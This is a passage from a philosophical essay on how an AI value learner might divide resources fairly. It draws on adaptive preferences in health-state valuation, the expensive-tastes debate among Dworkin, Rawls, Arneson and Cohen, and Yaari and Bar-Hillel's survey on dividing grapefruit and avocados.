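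These averages mix two comparisons. In 22 of the time trade-off estimates, patients and other people both scored a written description, and their scores differed by 0.02. In the other three, patients scored their own health, and the gap was 0.24. Peeters draws no conclusions from this contrast because three estimates are few and it is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Still, Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a "near-universal finding" that patients mostly rate their own health higher than the public rates the same EQ-5D state. Peeters suggests that Dolders and colleagues may have missed the difference because they treated several results from the same people as independent.

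A study of fracture patients also suggests that people may rate a health state differently when they live in it than when they imagine it. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* used time trade-off answers from 4,683 patients followed for 18 months after a fracture. Its scores agreed well with the one other set based on patients' experience and poorly with all the sets based on imagined health.

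### Why trusting patients can cost them a cure

Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.5 and patients score it at 0.8. (This gap is 0.3 rather than the 0.24 above to keep the arithmetic simple.) A cure that lasts ten years raises a patient's score to 1, so it is worth 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 healthy years by the public's scores and 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 by the patients'. Now suppose someone with the condition has a heart attack, and treatment would let them live ten more years with the condition. Saving them is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5 healthy years by the public's scores and 10 × 0.8 = 8 by the patients'.

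| Score for the condition | Ten-year cure | Ten years of life saved, condition remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patients, 0.8 | 2 | 8 |
| Someone who rates it as full health, 1 | 0 | 10 |

The two values always add up to ten, so a change in score that strengthens a patient's claim to one treatment weakens the claim to the other by the same amount. If each treatment costs £100,000 and the health system pays up to £30,000 per healthy year, it will pay for both under the public's scores, since each costs £20,000 per healthy year. Under the patients' scores, the rescue costs £12,500 per healthy year and the cure costs £50,000, so the system will pay only for the rescue. Ana's adaptation, by contrast, could only reduce her share of the common fund.

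This explains why people on both sides of the dispute claim to be protecting patients. It also complicates the worry that patients will exaggerate to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients tend to give high scores, which count against them when they need treatment that improves their health. They are right, but high scores help patients whose lives are in danger.

Trusting patients' ratings can raise their claim to a partial cure, even though it lowers their claim to a complete one, because patients may see large differences between conditions that healthy people consider about equally bad. Helgesson and colleagues cite the example of people paralysed on one side of the body, some of whom also cannot speak. Being able to speak makes a great difference to someone living with either condition. If the public scored paralysis at 0.20 with speech and 0.15 without it, and patients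 scored them at 0.6 and 0.4, ten years of restored speech would be worth half a healthy year by the public's scores and two healthy years by the patients'.

NICE's new scores show the same trade-off in practice, although in this case the public's own scores changed. NICE reports a comparison of the old and new scores in 39 past decisions. Total QALYs rose with the new scores in every one, both for patients who got the new treatment and for those who did not. The median cost per QALY fell by 12% for cancer medicines. For other medicines that improve life without lengthening it, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis, the median QALY gain fell by 37%, which raised the cost per QALY by 59%. NICE recognises that people with multiple sclerosis and some other disabling conditions could lose out. It does not expect a large effect on access, partly because most of these medicines had very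 small measured gains, so a modest price cut could make up the difference. The industry's assessment of 71 appraisals, which Lamb summarises, found that patients could lose access to some medicines.

American regulators have concentrated on treatment that extends life. Under *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, organisations that receive federal health funding may not deny a disabled person equal access to treatment by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". This protects disabled people more than using patients' own ratings would. If patients rate their lives at 0.8, saving a disabled person for ten years still counts as only 8 healthy years, while saving someone in full health for ten years counts as 10. A hospital could count both as 10 and continue to value the cure at 5, but it would no longer be using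 one scale, because saving and curing the same person would add up to 15 healthy years in a single decade. That inconsistency may be worth accepting. The Attorney General of Texas (2026) is asking a court to set aside the wider disability rule, arguing that it exceeds the law it implements and coerces the states.

### Acceptable and suspect kinds of adaptation

Whether we should correct patients' scores depends on why they are high. Brazier describes three groups of explanations from a 2003 paper by Peter Ubel and colleagues. The public may have a poor description of the condition and think only about what it takes away, forgetting that a person who can't walk still has friends, work and music. Patients may have come to use the scale differently. Or patients' lives may really have improved as they adjusted, in a way healthy people fail to foresee.

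The second explanation, which psychologists call response shift, makes scores the hardest to compare. If a patient has come to think of full health as "a good day in my condition", they could give 0.8 to the same life they would once have scored at 0.5. The fracture study found evidence of response shift in three of the five areas: mobility, self-care and usual activities.

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, ask which kinds of adaptation should count when a health system divides its money. Of the eight kinds they distinguish, three clearly favour listening to patients: developing new skills with the abilities they still have, finding other activities that serve the same purposes, and changing the purposes themselves. Their example of a new activity is a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up vigorous wheelchair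 exercise. Three other kinds make a patient's high rating suspect: denying how bad one's health is, forgetting what full health is like, and fatalistically expecting less from life.

The remaining two, a new understanding of health and a more stoical attitude, are hard to classify. Helgesson and colleagues found that both sides of the debate appeal to stoicism, supported by the same sentence from Menzel and colleagues. That sentence describes patients who make their happiness depend only on what they have come to see as achievable. Elster would want to know whether they had done so deliberately, which a score of 0.8 doesn't show.

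Even if we could identify the suspect part of a score, removing it would have a drawback. Suppose that 0.1 of the gap comes from lowered expectations. Correcting for this lowers the patients' score from 0.8 to 0.7, so the value of the cure rises from 2 healthy years to 3 and the value of the rescue falls from 8 to 7. A health system that made this correction to compensate people for having learnt to expect too little would also give them less priority in an emergency.

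Leaving the acceptable part of adaptation in the scores can also seem unfair. A patient who has worked hard for years to live well with a condition gains 2 healthy years from the cure, while one who has made no progress and scores the condition at 0.5 gains 5. If there is only enough money to cure one of them, the second patient gets the cure, and the first loses out because of their effort. Helgesson and colleagues list this objection among the arguments for using scores that leave adaptation out.

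Menzel and colleagues conclude that a health system should rely neither on patients alone nor on people who are only imagining the condition. They suggest that the public could set the scores after learning how patients adapt. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, argue that the scores should reflect the process of adapting rather than its outcome. Even counting both would change the figures. If a patient spends two years at 0.5 before reaching 0.8, ten years with the condition are worth 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4 healthy years, and an immediate cure is worth 2.6 rather than 2. An informed public would still have to decide how much weight to give to stoicism or denial, but it would do so knowingly.

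### Barnes's objection

In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes challenges the idea that physically disabled people's contentment needs explaining away. Most people's preferences have adjusted to their circumstances in some way, so adjustment alone can't discredit a preference. Calling a preference adaptive in the damaging sense also requires claiming that the person has settled for something worse. But the dispute is about whether being deaf, for example, is worse than being able to hear, and a deaf woman who says she is content is giving evidence on that question. Anyone who dismisses her evidence because she has adapted to something bad has already assumed that being deaf is worse.

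Barnes holds what she calls the mere-difference view, that disability is more like being gay than like being ill. On this view, disability may bring hardship, particularly in a society that treats disabled people badly, but it does not by itself make a life worse. The comparison shows what is wrong with applying the idea of adaptive preferences carelessly. If a gay man in a hostile society says he wouldn't want to be straight, few of us would now explain this by saying he has lost sight of something better.

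The argument is convincing against people whose only evidence of distortion is that the disabled person is content. It does not prove that the contentment is accurate, and it is weaker where we have other reasons to think a condition is harmful, as with constant pain or the malnutrition that Nussbaum describes. Nussbaum could reply that her list of central capabilities is a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's contentment. Barnes could then ask why that standard should require hearing or walking rather than the ability to communicate and get around. More data on satisfaction would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people need for a good life.

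Patients' own scores mostly fall between the two positions. Brazier, discussing Menzel and colleagues, says that people who have adapted to a condition would not necessarily choose it over full health. Someone with a time trade-off score of 0.8 would give up two years out of ten to be rid of the condition, so they are hardly resigned to it. Nor is the condition a mere difference to them, unless they would give up those years to escape inaccessible buildings and other people's prejudice. The score does not measure how much of the loss changes such as ramps would remove.

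Some deaf people value their state as highly as hearing people value theirs. If deafness scores 1, saving a deaf person's life counts in full, as Barnes would want, but treating deafness counts for nothing. In another article from 2009, *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes denies that her view would justify withholding medical treatment for disability. A health system can consistently value a deaf person's life fully and offer treatment to those who want it, but not if it uses the same number for both purposes.

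In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own good from preferences that are a poor guide to what justice owes them. A wheelchair user who has built a full life around other things may not want to vote in person. We can still think the polling station should have a ramp, without thinking she is irrational or mistaken about her own happiness. This is close to Sen's objection to using the widows' contentment to decide what they should get. The distinction lets us avoid telling disabled people that they have misjudged their lives, but it leaves open what they are owed, including whether a health system owes someone an expensive cure they do not want.

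### Two people with the same score

A value learner would face these difficulties in practice. Suppose it divides a budget between physiotherapy and emergency care, and that two people in its records lost the use of their legs three years ago. Both rate their health at 0.8, and neither has asked for physiotherapy in the past year. One has changed jobs, joined a wheelchair racing club and has no time for more appointments. The other rarely leaves home and has stopped asking because she thinks nothing will help. Because their ratings and requests are the same, the system would fit the same reward function to both.

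If the AI corrected for adaptation by treating both women as though they had said 0.5, it would give the second woman a better chance of physiotherapy. But it would also imply that the racer does not know how good her own life is, and it would reduce the value of extending her life by ten years from 8 healthy years to 5. Making no correction would respect the racer's judgement but leave the second woman at home, and a compromise score of 0.65 would be wrong for both women.

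The system could learn more by drawing on Menzel and colleagues' categories and asking what each woman now does, what she has tried, and what she has given up, rather than how satisfied she is. It could also make a specific offer, such as six free sessions with transport included. The racer would probably decline, and the second woman might accept once she believed the sessions could help. Neither would have to accept a lower score for her life to get treatment, and declining would not count against the racer in an emergency. Such an offer would be harder to make with a scarce and expensive cure, since the system could not offer it to everyone just to find out who wanted it.

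Corrections to the public's ratings may not all go in the same direction. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* notes that mental health seems to matter more than physical health in scores based on experience. If so, healthy people may overestimate how bad it is to be unable to walk and give too little weight to depression. A system that used wheelchair users' ratings to correct for the public's pessimism, and applied the same correction to everyone, could then underestimate how much a depressed patient needs help.

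## The man who wants plovers' eggs and old claret

An AI that equalises satisfaction might give too little to people like the Singur widows and the patients who rate their lives highly. It might also give too much to people like Clara, who needs 120 units where Ben needs 60. Whether Clara's share is too much depends largely on why she needs it. Few people would object if the units were medicine, but many would if they were wine, and the system would record the same satisfaction either way.

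### Arrow's two cases

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls compares how well off people are by their primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which people need whatever they want to do with their lives. In his review, *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) imagines one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before the insect phylloxera ruined most of France's vineyards in the nineteenth century. By Rawls's measure, they are equally well off if they have the same income. In case this seems too silly to matter, Arrow adds a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If an equal income doesn't make him as well off as they are, Rawls must add health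 to the list of primary goods, and somebody then has to decide how much income makes up for how much illness.

Arrow used his two cases to criticise Rawls's measure, not to argue that society should pay for the claret, but they are also a problem for equal satisfaction. Both people need more than others do to reach the same level of satisfaction. Most of us would like to help the haemophiliac and let the claret drinker pay for his own dinner. Neither measure gives us a reason to treat them differently, because both have enough if we look only at income and too little if we look only at satisfaction.

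### Louis cultivates a taste

In *What Is Equality?*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1981) used the claret drinker to argue against equal welfare. Welfare can mean enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences, and the argument is much the same for both. Suppose that in a society where everyone has equal welfare, a man called Louis sets out to acquire a taste for plovers' eggs and ancient claret because he thinks it will make his life better in some way. Once he has the taste, his old income gives him less welfare than other people, so a society committed to equal welfare has to raise his income and lower theirs. Dworkin expects egalitarians to reject this because they think paying Louis more would be unequal treatment, not because they think other considerations outweigh his claim to equality.

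The obvious reason to refuse Louis is that he chose his taste. Dworkin replies that this counts against Louis only if he already has his fair share and is asking for more. That share can't be the one that would make his welfare equal to other people's, because that is what he is asking for. So anyone who refuses him must have some other idea of a fair share, and has already given up equal welfare. Dworkin concludes that we should equalise resources instead, and he defines equal resources using an imaginary auction and insurance market.

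Suppose Clara once needed 60 units, as Ben does, and taught herself to need 120. Under the equal-satisfaction rule her share rises, but her satisfaction falls along with everyone else's. Someone who cared only about being satisfied would not have done this. Louis also cultivated his tastes deliberately, so he must think a life with refined tastes is better in some way other than how satisfied he is. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, quotes Dworkin's view that acting so deliberately makes Louis's claim, if anything, weaker than that of someone who tries an expensive treat on a whim and gets hooked.

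A more general version of the argument concerns Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, good health and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks that any busy life is valuable, while Jill thinks that a life like theirs is close to failure. To make them rate their lives equally highly, we would have to take money from Jack and give it to Jill, and Dworkin sees no reason to do that. He says we should compare how much each can reasonably regret, and nobody can reasonably regret not having an unfairly large share. We therefore need to know what a fair share is before we can compare their welfare. This is a serious problem for an AI that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 1, because it would reward people for having high standards.

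### Rawls on responsibility for ends

Rawls defended his measure against this kind of example in a 1982 essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*. He compares a person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with one who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thinks it fair to give them the same income, because citizens help to form their own aims and we can expect them to manage on a fair share. Objecting would mean treating their preferences as cravings that just happen to them. Rawls adds that people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could reasonably expect, so it would be unfair to give them less now to spare others the results of "their lack of foresight or self-discipline".

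This is striking in a defence of equality, because Ana also adjusted her wants to her expected income. Rawls treats such adjustment as responsible behaviour, while Sen treats it as a reason to distrust what people say they want. Both can be right, depending on whether the income people adjusted to was fair. Someone who learns to live within a fair share has shown foresight, but a widow who has learned to want no more than two meals a day has fitted her wants to an unfair share, and nobody should hold her to them. So Rawls's argument works only where shares are already fair, and an AI system that has just met Ana can't use it to tell whether hers was.

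Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, accepts that Rawls's argument defeats equal welfare, but denies that it supports primary goods. If people shouldn't get extra for tastes they are responsible for, the natural conclusion is that they should get extra for tastes they aren't responsible for. Cohen also finds the argument hard to reconcile with what Rawls says about effort. Rawls opposes rewarding people for trying hard, because ability and circumstances influence how hard they try, and nobody can separate that influence from what is to their credit. Cohen asks why people who are partly responsible for their effort should get no reward for it, when people who are partly responsible for an expensive taste must pay its full cost.

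### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, keeps welfare as the measure but equalises people's chances of getting it. He imagines a person at the start of adult life facing a branching tree of choices, where each path offers some expected degree of preference satisfaction over a lifetime. Two people have equal opportunity if their best paths offer the same expected satisfaction, as do their second-best paths, and so on. Society must also make up for differences in people's ability to see the prudent path and stick to it, unless those differences are their own fault. Examples include guardrails at cliff edges, which protect careless walkers, and compulsory saving for old age, which helps people who plan badly.

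This separates Arrow's two cases. Louis gets nothing extra because he left an ordinary path that was open to him, while the haemophiliac gets the treatment because he never had a path as good as other people's. If Clara taught herself to need 120 units, the system would divide the fund as though she still needed 60. She would receive 43 units and be satisfied to degree 0.36, and Ana and Ben would stay at 0.71. If she couldn't have avoided the taste, she would get the 60 units that equal satisfaction gives her.

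It also weakens Dworkin's argument that only someone with a separate theory of fair shares can refuse Louis. As Cohen points out, we could define fair shares as those that give people equal opportunities for welfare. We would then have a reason to refuse Louis without equalising resources. I find it hard to see how Dworkin could answer this, although he has other arguments against using welfare at all.

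In a 1995 postscript, Arneson corrected his earlier claim that any inequality left under equal opportunity for welfare would be within people's control. Smith and Jones can start with equal prospects and make equally sensible choices, and then lightning can strike Smith. A stricter version would require that they end up with equal welfare if both behave prudently, but it would also compensate people who agreed to gamble and lost. A deeper problem is that if causes beyond our control determine everything we do, nobody is responsible for any taste. Arneson accepts that equal opportunity for welfare would then amount to equal welfare, so the man who wants plovers' eggs would be owed the extra resources he needs to be as well off as everyone else.

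### Cohen's distinction between choice and luck

Cohen agrees with Arneson about Louis but thinks welfare is too narrow a measure. He describes a man whose legs are paralysed. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking how miserable he is, and would still do so if, like Tiny Tim in *A Christmas Carol*, he had a gift for being happy. This suggests that a lack of resources matters in itself. The man can also move his arms unusually well, but suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would pay for that too, although the medicine doesn't make up for any lack of ability, so pain must also matter in itself. Cohen proposes compensating people for either kind of disadvantage if they could not have avoided it and cannot now overcome it. He calls this equal access to advantage, and admits that he has no systematic way of adding the two kinds together.

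Cohen disagrees with Dworkin about tastes that people didn't choose. Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and he hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Dworkin would say that they have equal resources, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres. He suggests that photography might be expensive simply because fewer people do it, so camera makers can't spread their costs as widely as fishing-rod makers. Paul would then be paying more because his interests differ from his neighbours'.

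Dworkin makes an exception for cravings. If a person wishes they didn't have a taste, because it frustrates them and gets in the way of what they want to do with their life, he treats it as a handicap and would compensate for it. Otherwise, he thinks people identify with their tastes as part of who they are, unlike their health or talents, and should form their ambitions with a sense of the resources these take from others. Cohen replies that many people in the grip of a craving have never stepped back to ask whether they want it. But a lover of Alban Berg's music who can't afford concerts doesn't want to stop loving Berg, and only wishes the tickets were cheaper. He can take responsibility for his taste and still deny responsibility for its price.

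### Tastes that became expensive

Cohen made this last point central in *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), and Knight explains the change with an example. Steve and Harry have £10 each. Steve gets ten units of welfare from a £10 steak, and Harry gets ten from a £2 hamburger, so Steve can reach ten units and Harry can reach 50. Steve cultivated his taste on purpose, which would seem to disqualify him. But steaks also cost £2 at the time, and he could not reasonably have foreseen the rise. Dworkin calls this bad price luck, as opposed to the bad preference luck of having wants that happen to be costly. Cohen now held that what matters is whether people are responsible for the expense of their tastes.

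Steve's case is sympathetic, but compensating him for his bad luck would cost Harry a lot. If each can buy fractions of a meal and we divide their £20 to equalise their welfare, Steve gets £16.67 and Harry gets £3.33. Both reach about 17 units. Harry loses 33 units so that Steve can gain fewer than seven. Somebody has to bear the cost when steak becomes scarce, and under Cohen's principle people who don't eat steak share it.

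Cohen also revised his view of tastes that rest on a judgement of value. He contrasts them with "brute" tastes such as his own liking for Diet Coke, a liking he doesn't particularly approve of. If someone loves an art form because they think it is worth loving, Cohen no longer thinks they should have to pay for the taste merely because they chose to develop it or could now unlearn it. We can't reasonably expect them to turn against something so deep in them. Cohen therefore takes people's identification with their tastes as a reason to help them, though Dworkin had thought it was a reason to let them pay.

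Knight argues that this comes close to bringing back equal welfare. People who deliberately acquire a taste nearly always do so because they see some value in it, or at least in trying new things. Even a man who orders Diet Coke because of the roll of a die presumably sees some value in living by dice. Louis certainly sees value in claret, so Cohen's view would require compensating him for it. Cohen wanted to exclude snobs who like a thing because it is expensive, but Knight can't see why their judgements should count for less than other people's, and neither could Dworkin. Knight more modestly suggests that a strong conviction may make someone less responsible for acquiring a taste, and that we should use our best account of responsibility to judge how much less. That seems right to me, and it doesn't affect the point about prices, since Steve's complaint doesn't depend on how highly he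 thinks of steak.

### Would Louis call himself worse off?

Dworkin's defenders have another way to use the idea that people identify with their tastes. Under what they call the continuity test, one person can demand compensation from another only if the claimant believes they are worse off, all things considered. Louis typically thinks his life is at least as good as his neighbour's life of beer and crisps, and would refuse to swap. He would therefore be asking for money from someone he doesn't consider better off. The test is attractive because people who share a society should be able to justify their claims to each other in terms that fit what they believe about their own lives.

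The test may let in more claims than its defenders want. Arneson describes two poor tribes that receive the same government subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, members of the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy while remaining fully committed to their religion. They think they are worse off because they can no longer afford to live by it, and they needn't think their way of life is worse than the other tribe's. Paul could say the same about photography. So whether people count as worse off in their own judgment depends on whether we ask them about their ideals or about how far they can realise them.

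The test may also exclude people who ought to have a claim. A widow at Singur who sincerely thought herself no worse off than her neighbours would fail it, however ill she was. Cohen raises a similar doubt about someone whose life is blighted by guilt over a religious command that the rest of us don't believe exists. The believer can't consistently ask for help, but it isn't obvious that his belief should settle what we owe him. A defender of the test could borrow Sen's distinction and ask for the widow's considered judgement rather than her contentment, but that would not help a widow whose judgement had adapted too.

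### What compensation does to people's choices

Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, observes that expensive tastes have served as evidence for very different theories, including Dworkin's, Rawls's and Arneson's, and that much of the dispute is about whether people choose their tastes. Under the usual argument, people who were born with an expensive taste or absorbed it when young are excused, but those who cultivated one freely, or would have chosen to if asked, have no claim. A woman who grew up drinking claret, and would have taken it up anyway, could therefore lose her claim even though she never chose the taste.

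Choice also matters for a practical reason, because compensation affects what people choose. Suppose 1,000 people each need 60 units and share a fund of 30,000. Each gets 30 units and is satisfied to degree 0.5. One of them then acquires a taste that doubles her needs. Under the equal-satisfaction rule she gets almost 60 units, and her satisfaction falls by only a thousandth, because the loss is spread across all 1,000 people. If she had to manage on 30 units, it would fall by half. But if everyone acquires such a taste, each person gets 30 units again and is satisfied only to degree 0.25. Refusing to compensate people for chosen tastes removes the incentive to acquire them. Compensating people for unchosen tastes doesn't create that incentive, at least for the people who have them, since they can't choose their own upbringing.

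Louis himself wasn't after a subsidy, and I doubt that many people would train their palates to get one, since it would be much easier to lie about their tastes.

### What a value learner could find out

If Ben tells the system that he needs 120 units instead of 60, the three reported needs add up to 260, and everyone gets 0.38 of what they reported. Ben's share rises from 30 units to about 46. Clara's falls from 60 to 46, and Ana's from 10 to under 8. The system records all three people as equally satisfied, but Ben really has 0.77 of what he wants. He can do better still. If he reports b units, while Ana and Clara report 140 between them, he receives

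100 × b / (140 + b),

which keeps rising as b rises. By reporting 210 he would get the full 60 units that he actually wants, and leave Ana with fewer than 6.

If all three doubled their figures, they would get their honest shares back, so the rule disadvantages only those who exaggerate less than others. Someone like Ana, who has learned to expect little, seems unlikely to be good at exaggerating. Lying is also a problem under the rule that maximises total satisfaction, which puts people with small needs first. Clara could report a need of 59 units and receive 59, instead of the 20 she would get by being honest.

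Arrow discusses the same difficulty with taxes. A government could in theory tax people on what they are able to earn, so that nobody could lower their taxes by working less, but practical economists assume that people wouldn't report their abilities truthfully when doing so would cost them so much. A value learner that watches what people do is harder to fool than one that asks them. To pass for a claret lover, Ben would have to drink claret. That would put him off if he had to buy it himself, but not if the common fund was paying.

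Even if everyone were honest, the system would need to know things about Clara that her present choices don't reveal. The table shows how it would divide the 100 units on different views of her taste. (In the last row Ana keeps only the 20 units she can use.)

| How the system treats Clara's taste | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| She could not have avoided it | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| She is half responsible, so it counts her as needing 90 | 12 | 35 | 53 |
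| She chose it, so it counts her as needing 60 | 14 | 43 | 43 |
| Her taste is irrelevant, and people get equal amounts | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Clara behaves the same way in every row, so the system would fit the same reward function to her each time. The middle rows follow Cohen, who thinks that choices can be more or less genuine, depending for instance on how much the person knew, and that compensation should vary accordingly. Years of records might show when Clara's taste changed, but not whether she meant to change it. The system might even have changed her taste itself by recommending slightly better wines over those years, in which case it would be judging her responsibility for a taste it had helped to create.

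Cohen's later question about prices would be easier to answer than the question of why Steve likes steak. Prices are public, and Steve's old receipts would show that he was buying steak when it cost £2, though not whether he had been warned that the price would rise.

Arneson expected public agencies to be "staggeringly ignorant" of the facts they would need to apply his principle, and was willing to let them use equal resources as a rough substitute. An AI system that talks with people every day would know far more than those agencies did. But Arneson also worried that we don't trust governments with such information, and better technology makes that problem worse. Cohen jokes about an official from a Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether you are, by any chance, unusually happy today. Such visits are unnecessary if everyone gets an equal share, and Ben can't increase his share by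 exaggerating. This is a strong practical argument for equal shares, even for someone who thinks Paul is right to complain.

### Religious observance and minority languages

The burdens of religion are harder to dismiss than Louis's expensive tastes, because nobody needs plovers' eggs. Cohen notes that people often don't choose their religion any more than they choose their language, since both usually come from their upbringing. His original principle would therefore give them a claim to help with the burdens of their religion. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon objected that this would mean compensating people for having a religion that makes them feel guilty, which seems absurd when they believe that they ought to feel guilty. Cohen then revised the principle so that people have a claim only if they didn't choose the disadvantage and would choose to be without it. Believers have no claim over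 their guilt, because they wouldn't choose to be rid of it, but a poor believer with a duty to go on a pilgrimage could still claim help with the fare, which they would gladly be without.

Scanlon also denies that the strength of a person's want determines the strength of his claim to help. A man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with food would be. Cohen thinks the man may still have some claim, unless his god wants the monument because it is expensive. Under equal resources, he has the same freedom and income as everyone else and pays for the monument himself. Arneson would ask whether he was brought up in the religion or converted as an adult, since he might be responsible for a conversion. A value learner that went only by how much people want things would give the monument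 the same weight as the food.

The same arguments extend to minority languages. Suppose it costs £20,000 to write a school textbook in any language. That is £2 each for 10,000 pupils, but £200 each for 100. The 100 pupils are in Paul's position, paying more because few people want what they want. Cohen would presumably subsidise their books, because they didn't choose their language and would happily keep it without the extra expense. Arneson would probably agree, at least for those who could change languages only at great personal sacrifice.

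Dworkin's theory seems to treat speakers of a minority language differently depending on whether they also know the majority language. Those who know only the minority language lack a useful ability, which Dworkin counts as lacking a resource. Those who know both but prefer to read in the minority language have an expensive taste that they identify with, so they have no claim to support. People would then lose support just when they had made the effort to become bilingual, which many would resent.

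An AI that equalised satisfaction would pay for the textbooks, but it would pay for Louis's claret on the same grounds, since a bottle may also cost £200 and he may want it just as much. It might also overlook some speakers who have stopped asking for anything but the majority language because they had to use it at school and in every public office. The system would then record their taste as cheap, even though it used to be expensive.

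## Dividing grapefruit and avocados by need or by taste

An AI that pays for textbooks and claret on the same grounds ignores the difference between what people need and what they like. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, measured how much that difference matters to people. Between 1978 and 1980, they added a question about sharing fruit to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination. Each applicant saw one version and had five minutes to answer it.

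### Vitamins and prices

In the first version, Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrammes of vitamin F from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 from either. Both want the fruit only for the vitamin, the more the better, and they can't trade afterwards. The question is which of five divisions is the most just.

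Jones has no use for avocados, so suppose that Smith gets all 12, which give him 600 milligrammes. If Jones gets g grapefruit and Smith gets the rest, they absorb equal amounts when

100g = 600 + 50(12 − g),

which gives g = 8. Jones then has 8 grapefruit, Smith has 4 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and each absorbs 800 milligrammes. Giving Jones all the grapefruit would raise the total from 1,600 to 1,800 milligrammes, but he would get twice as much as Smith. Of the 163 people who answered, 82% chose the equal division and 2% chose the one with the greatest total.

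Another version keeps the same numbers but describes tastes instead of medical needs. Jones will buy any number of grapefruit at up to $1.00 a pound and detests avocados. Smith likes the two fruits equally and will buy either at up to $0.50 a pound. They are in the same income-tax bracket. In this version, only 28% of 122 people chose the division that equalised benefit, measured by what each would pay, and 35% gave Jones all the grapefruit.

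Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's benefit from each fruit. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each division. Smith gets all the avocados in every named division except the first.

| Smith's benefit per fruit | People asked | Half of each fruit | Equal benefit | All grapefruit to Jones | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg of vitamin | 163 | 8 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
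| 20 mg of vitamin | 146 | 4 | 82 | 3 | 11 |
| 9.1 mg of vitamin | 52 | 17 | 38 | 12 | 33 |
| 50 cents a pound | 122 | 9 | 28 | 35 | 28 |
| 20 cents a pound | 102 | 12 | 6 | 47 | 35 |

When Smith gets only 20 milligrammes from each fruit, Smith needs two and a half times as much fruit to get the same benefit. Dividing the fruit so that both benefit equally now leaves Jones with only 4 grapefruit, and 82% still chose that division. When the difference was in taste and the price Smith would pay fell to 20 cents, support for the same division dropped to 6%. Most people were willing to compensate for a poor metabolism, as they presumably would for Arrow's haemophilia, but few would compensate for not liking fruit much.

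Their willingness to help with needs also had a limit. If Smith gets only 9.1 milligrammes from each fruit, an equal division of the nutrient gives each person about 200 milligrammes and leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit. Compared with the original division, Jones loses 600 milligrammes so that Smith can gain 55. Equality was still the most popular answer, but only 38% chose it. With 52 people, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Another 27% gave Smith all the avocados and each person six grapefruit, the only fruit that both can use.

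The answers also count against measuring everyone's satisfaction from 0 to 1, where 1 means getting the whole shipment. If Jones gets 8 of the 12 grapefruit, he has two-thirds of what he wants, and Smith has 16 of the 24 fruits he can use, also two-thirds. This remains true however little Smith absorbs from each fruit, because the most he could get shrinks in proportion to what he does get. The equal-satisfaction rule would therefore still give Jones 8 grapefruit when Smith absorbs only 20 milligrammes from each fruit, although Jones would absorb 800 milligrammes in total and Smith 320. Only 7% chose that division. Most people wanted to equalise milligrammes, which measure the same thing for both men, but a record of choices doesn't contain a unit that can be compared between people in this way.

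### What a reward function leaves out

Even a value learner that got all the numbers right would store the same two reward functions for the vitamins as for the prices, so any rule that used only reward functions would divide the fruit the same way both times. People divide the fruit differently in the two versions, so a system that stores only a reward function lacks information that they treat as decisive. Yaari and Bar-Hillel make the same complaint about nine formal methods of division, each of which gives the same answer to both versions. These methods include maximising the total, helping the worst-off, several models of bargaining, and trade from equal starting shares.

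Having the system label each want as a need or a taste might not fix this, because many wants are a mixture of the two. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. Those materials might count as a need, a taste or a condition of doing productive work.

Even correctly labelling a benefit as a need or a taste might not be enough to tell which division people will think is fair. In a further version, both people have medical needs. Jones needs vitamin F, which is found only in grapefruit, but his body can't use it without half as much vitamin G, which is found only in avocados. Smith needs only vitamin G. The possible combinations of benefit are the same as in the first version, including 800 each, or 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. Yet only 37% of 110 people chose equality this time, and 38% chose 1,200 and 600, up from 2% before.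 A likely reason is that this outcome now comes from giving each person six avocados and giving Jones the grapefruit, which Smith can't use, so the division of fruit seems fair even though the benefits are unequal.

False beliefs can also produce the same reward functions. When Jones and Smith differed only in their beliefs about how much vitamin the fruits contain, 51% of 145 people equalised the amount of vitamin each believed he was getting. Another 34% ignored the beliefs and gave each person half of everything.

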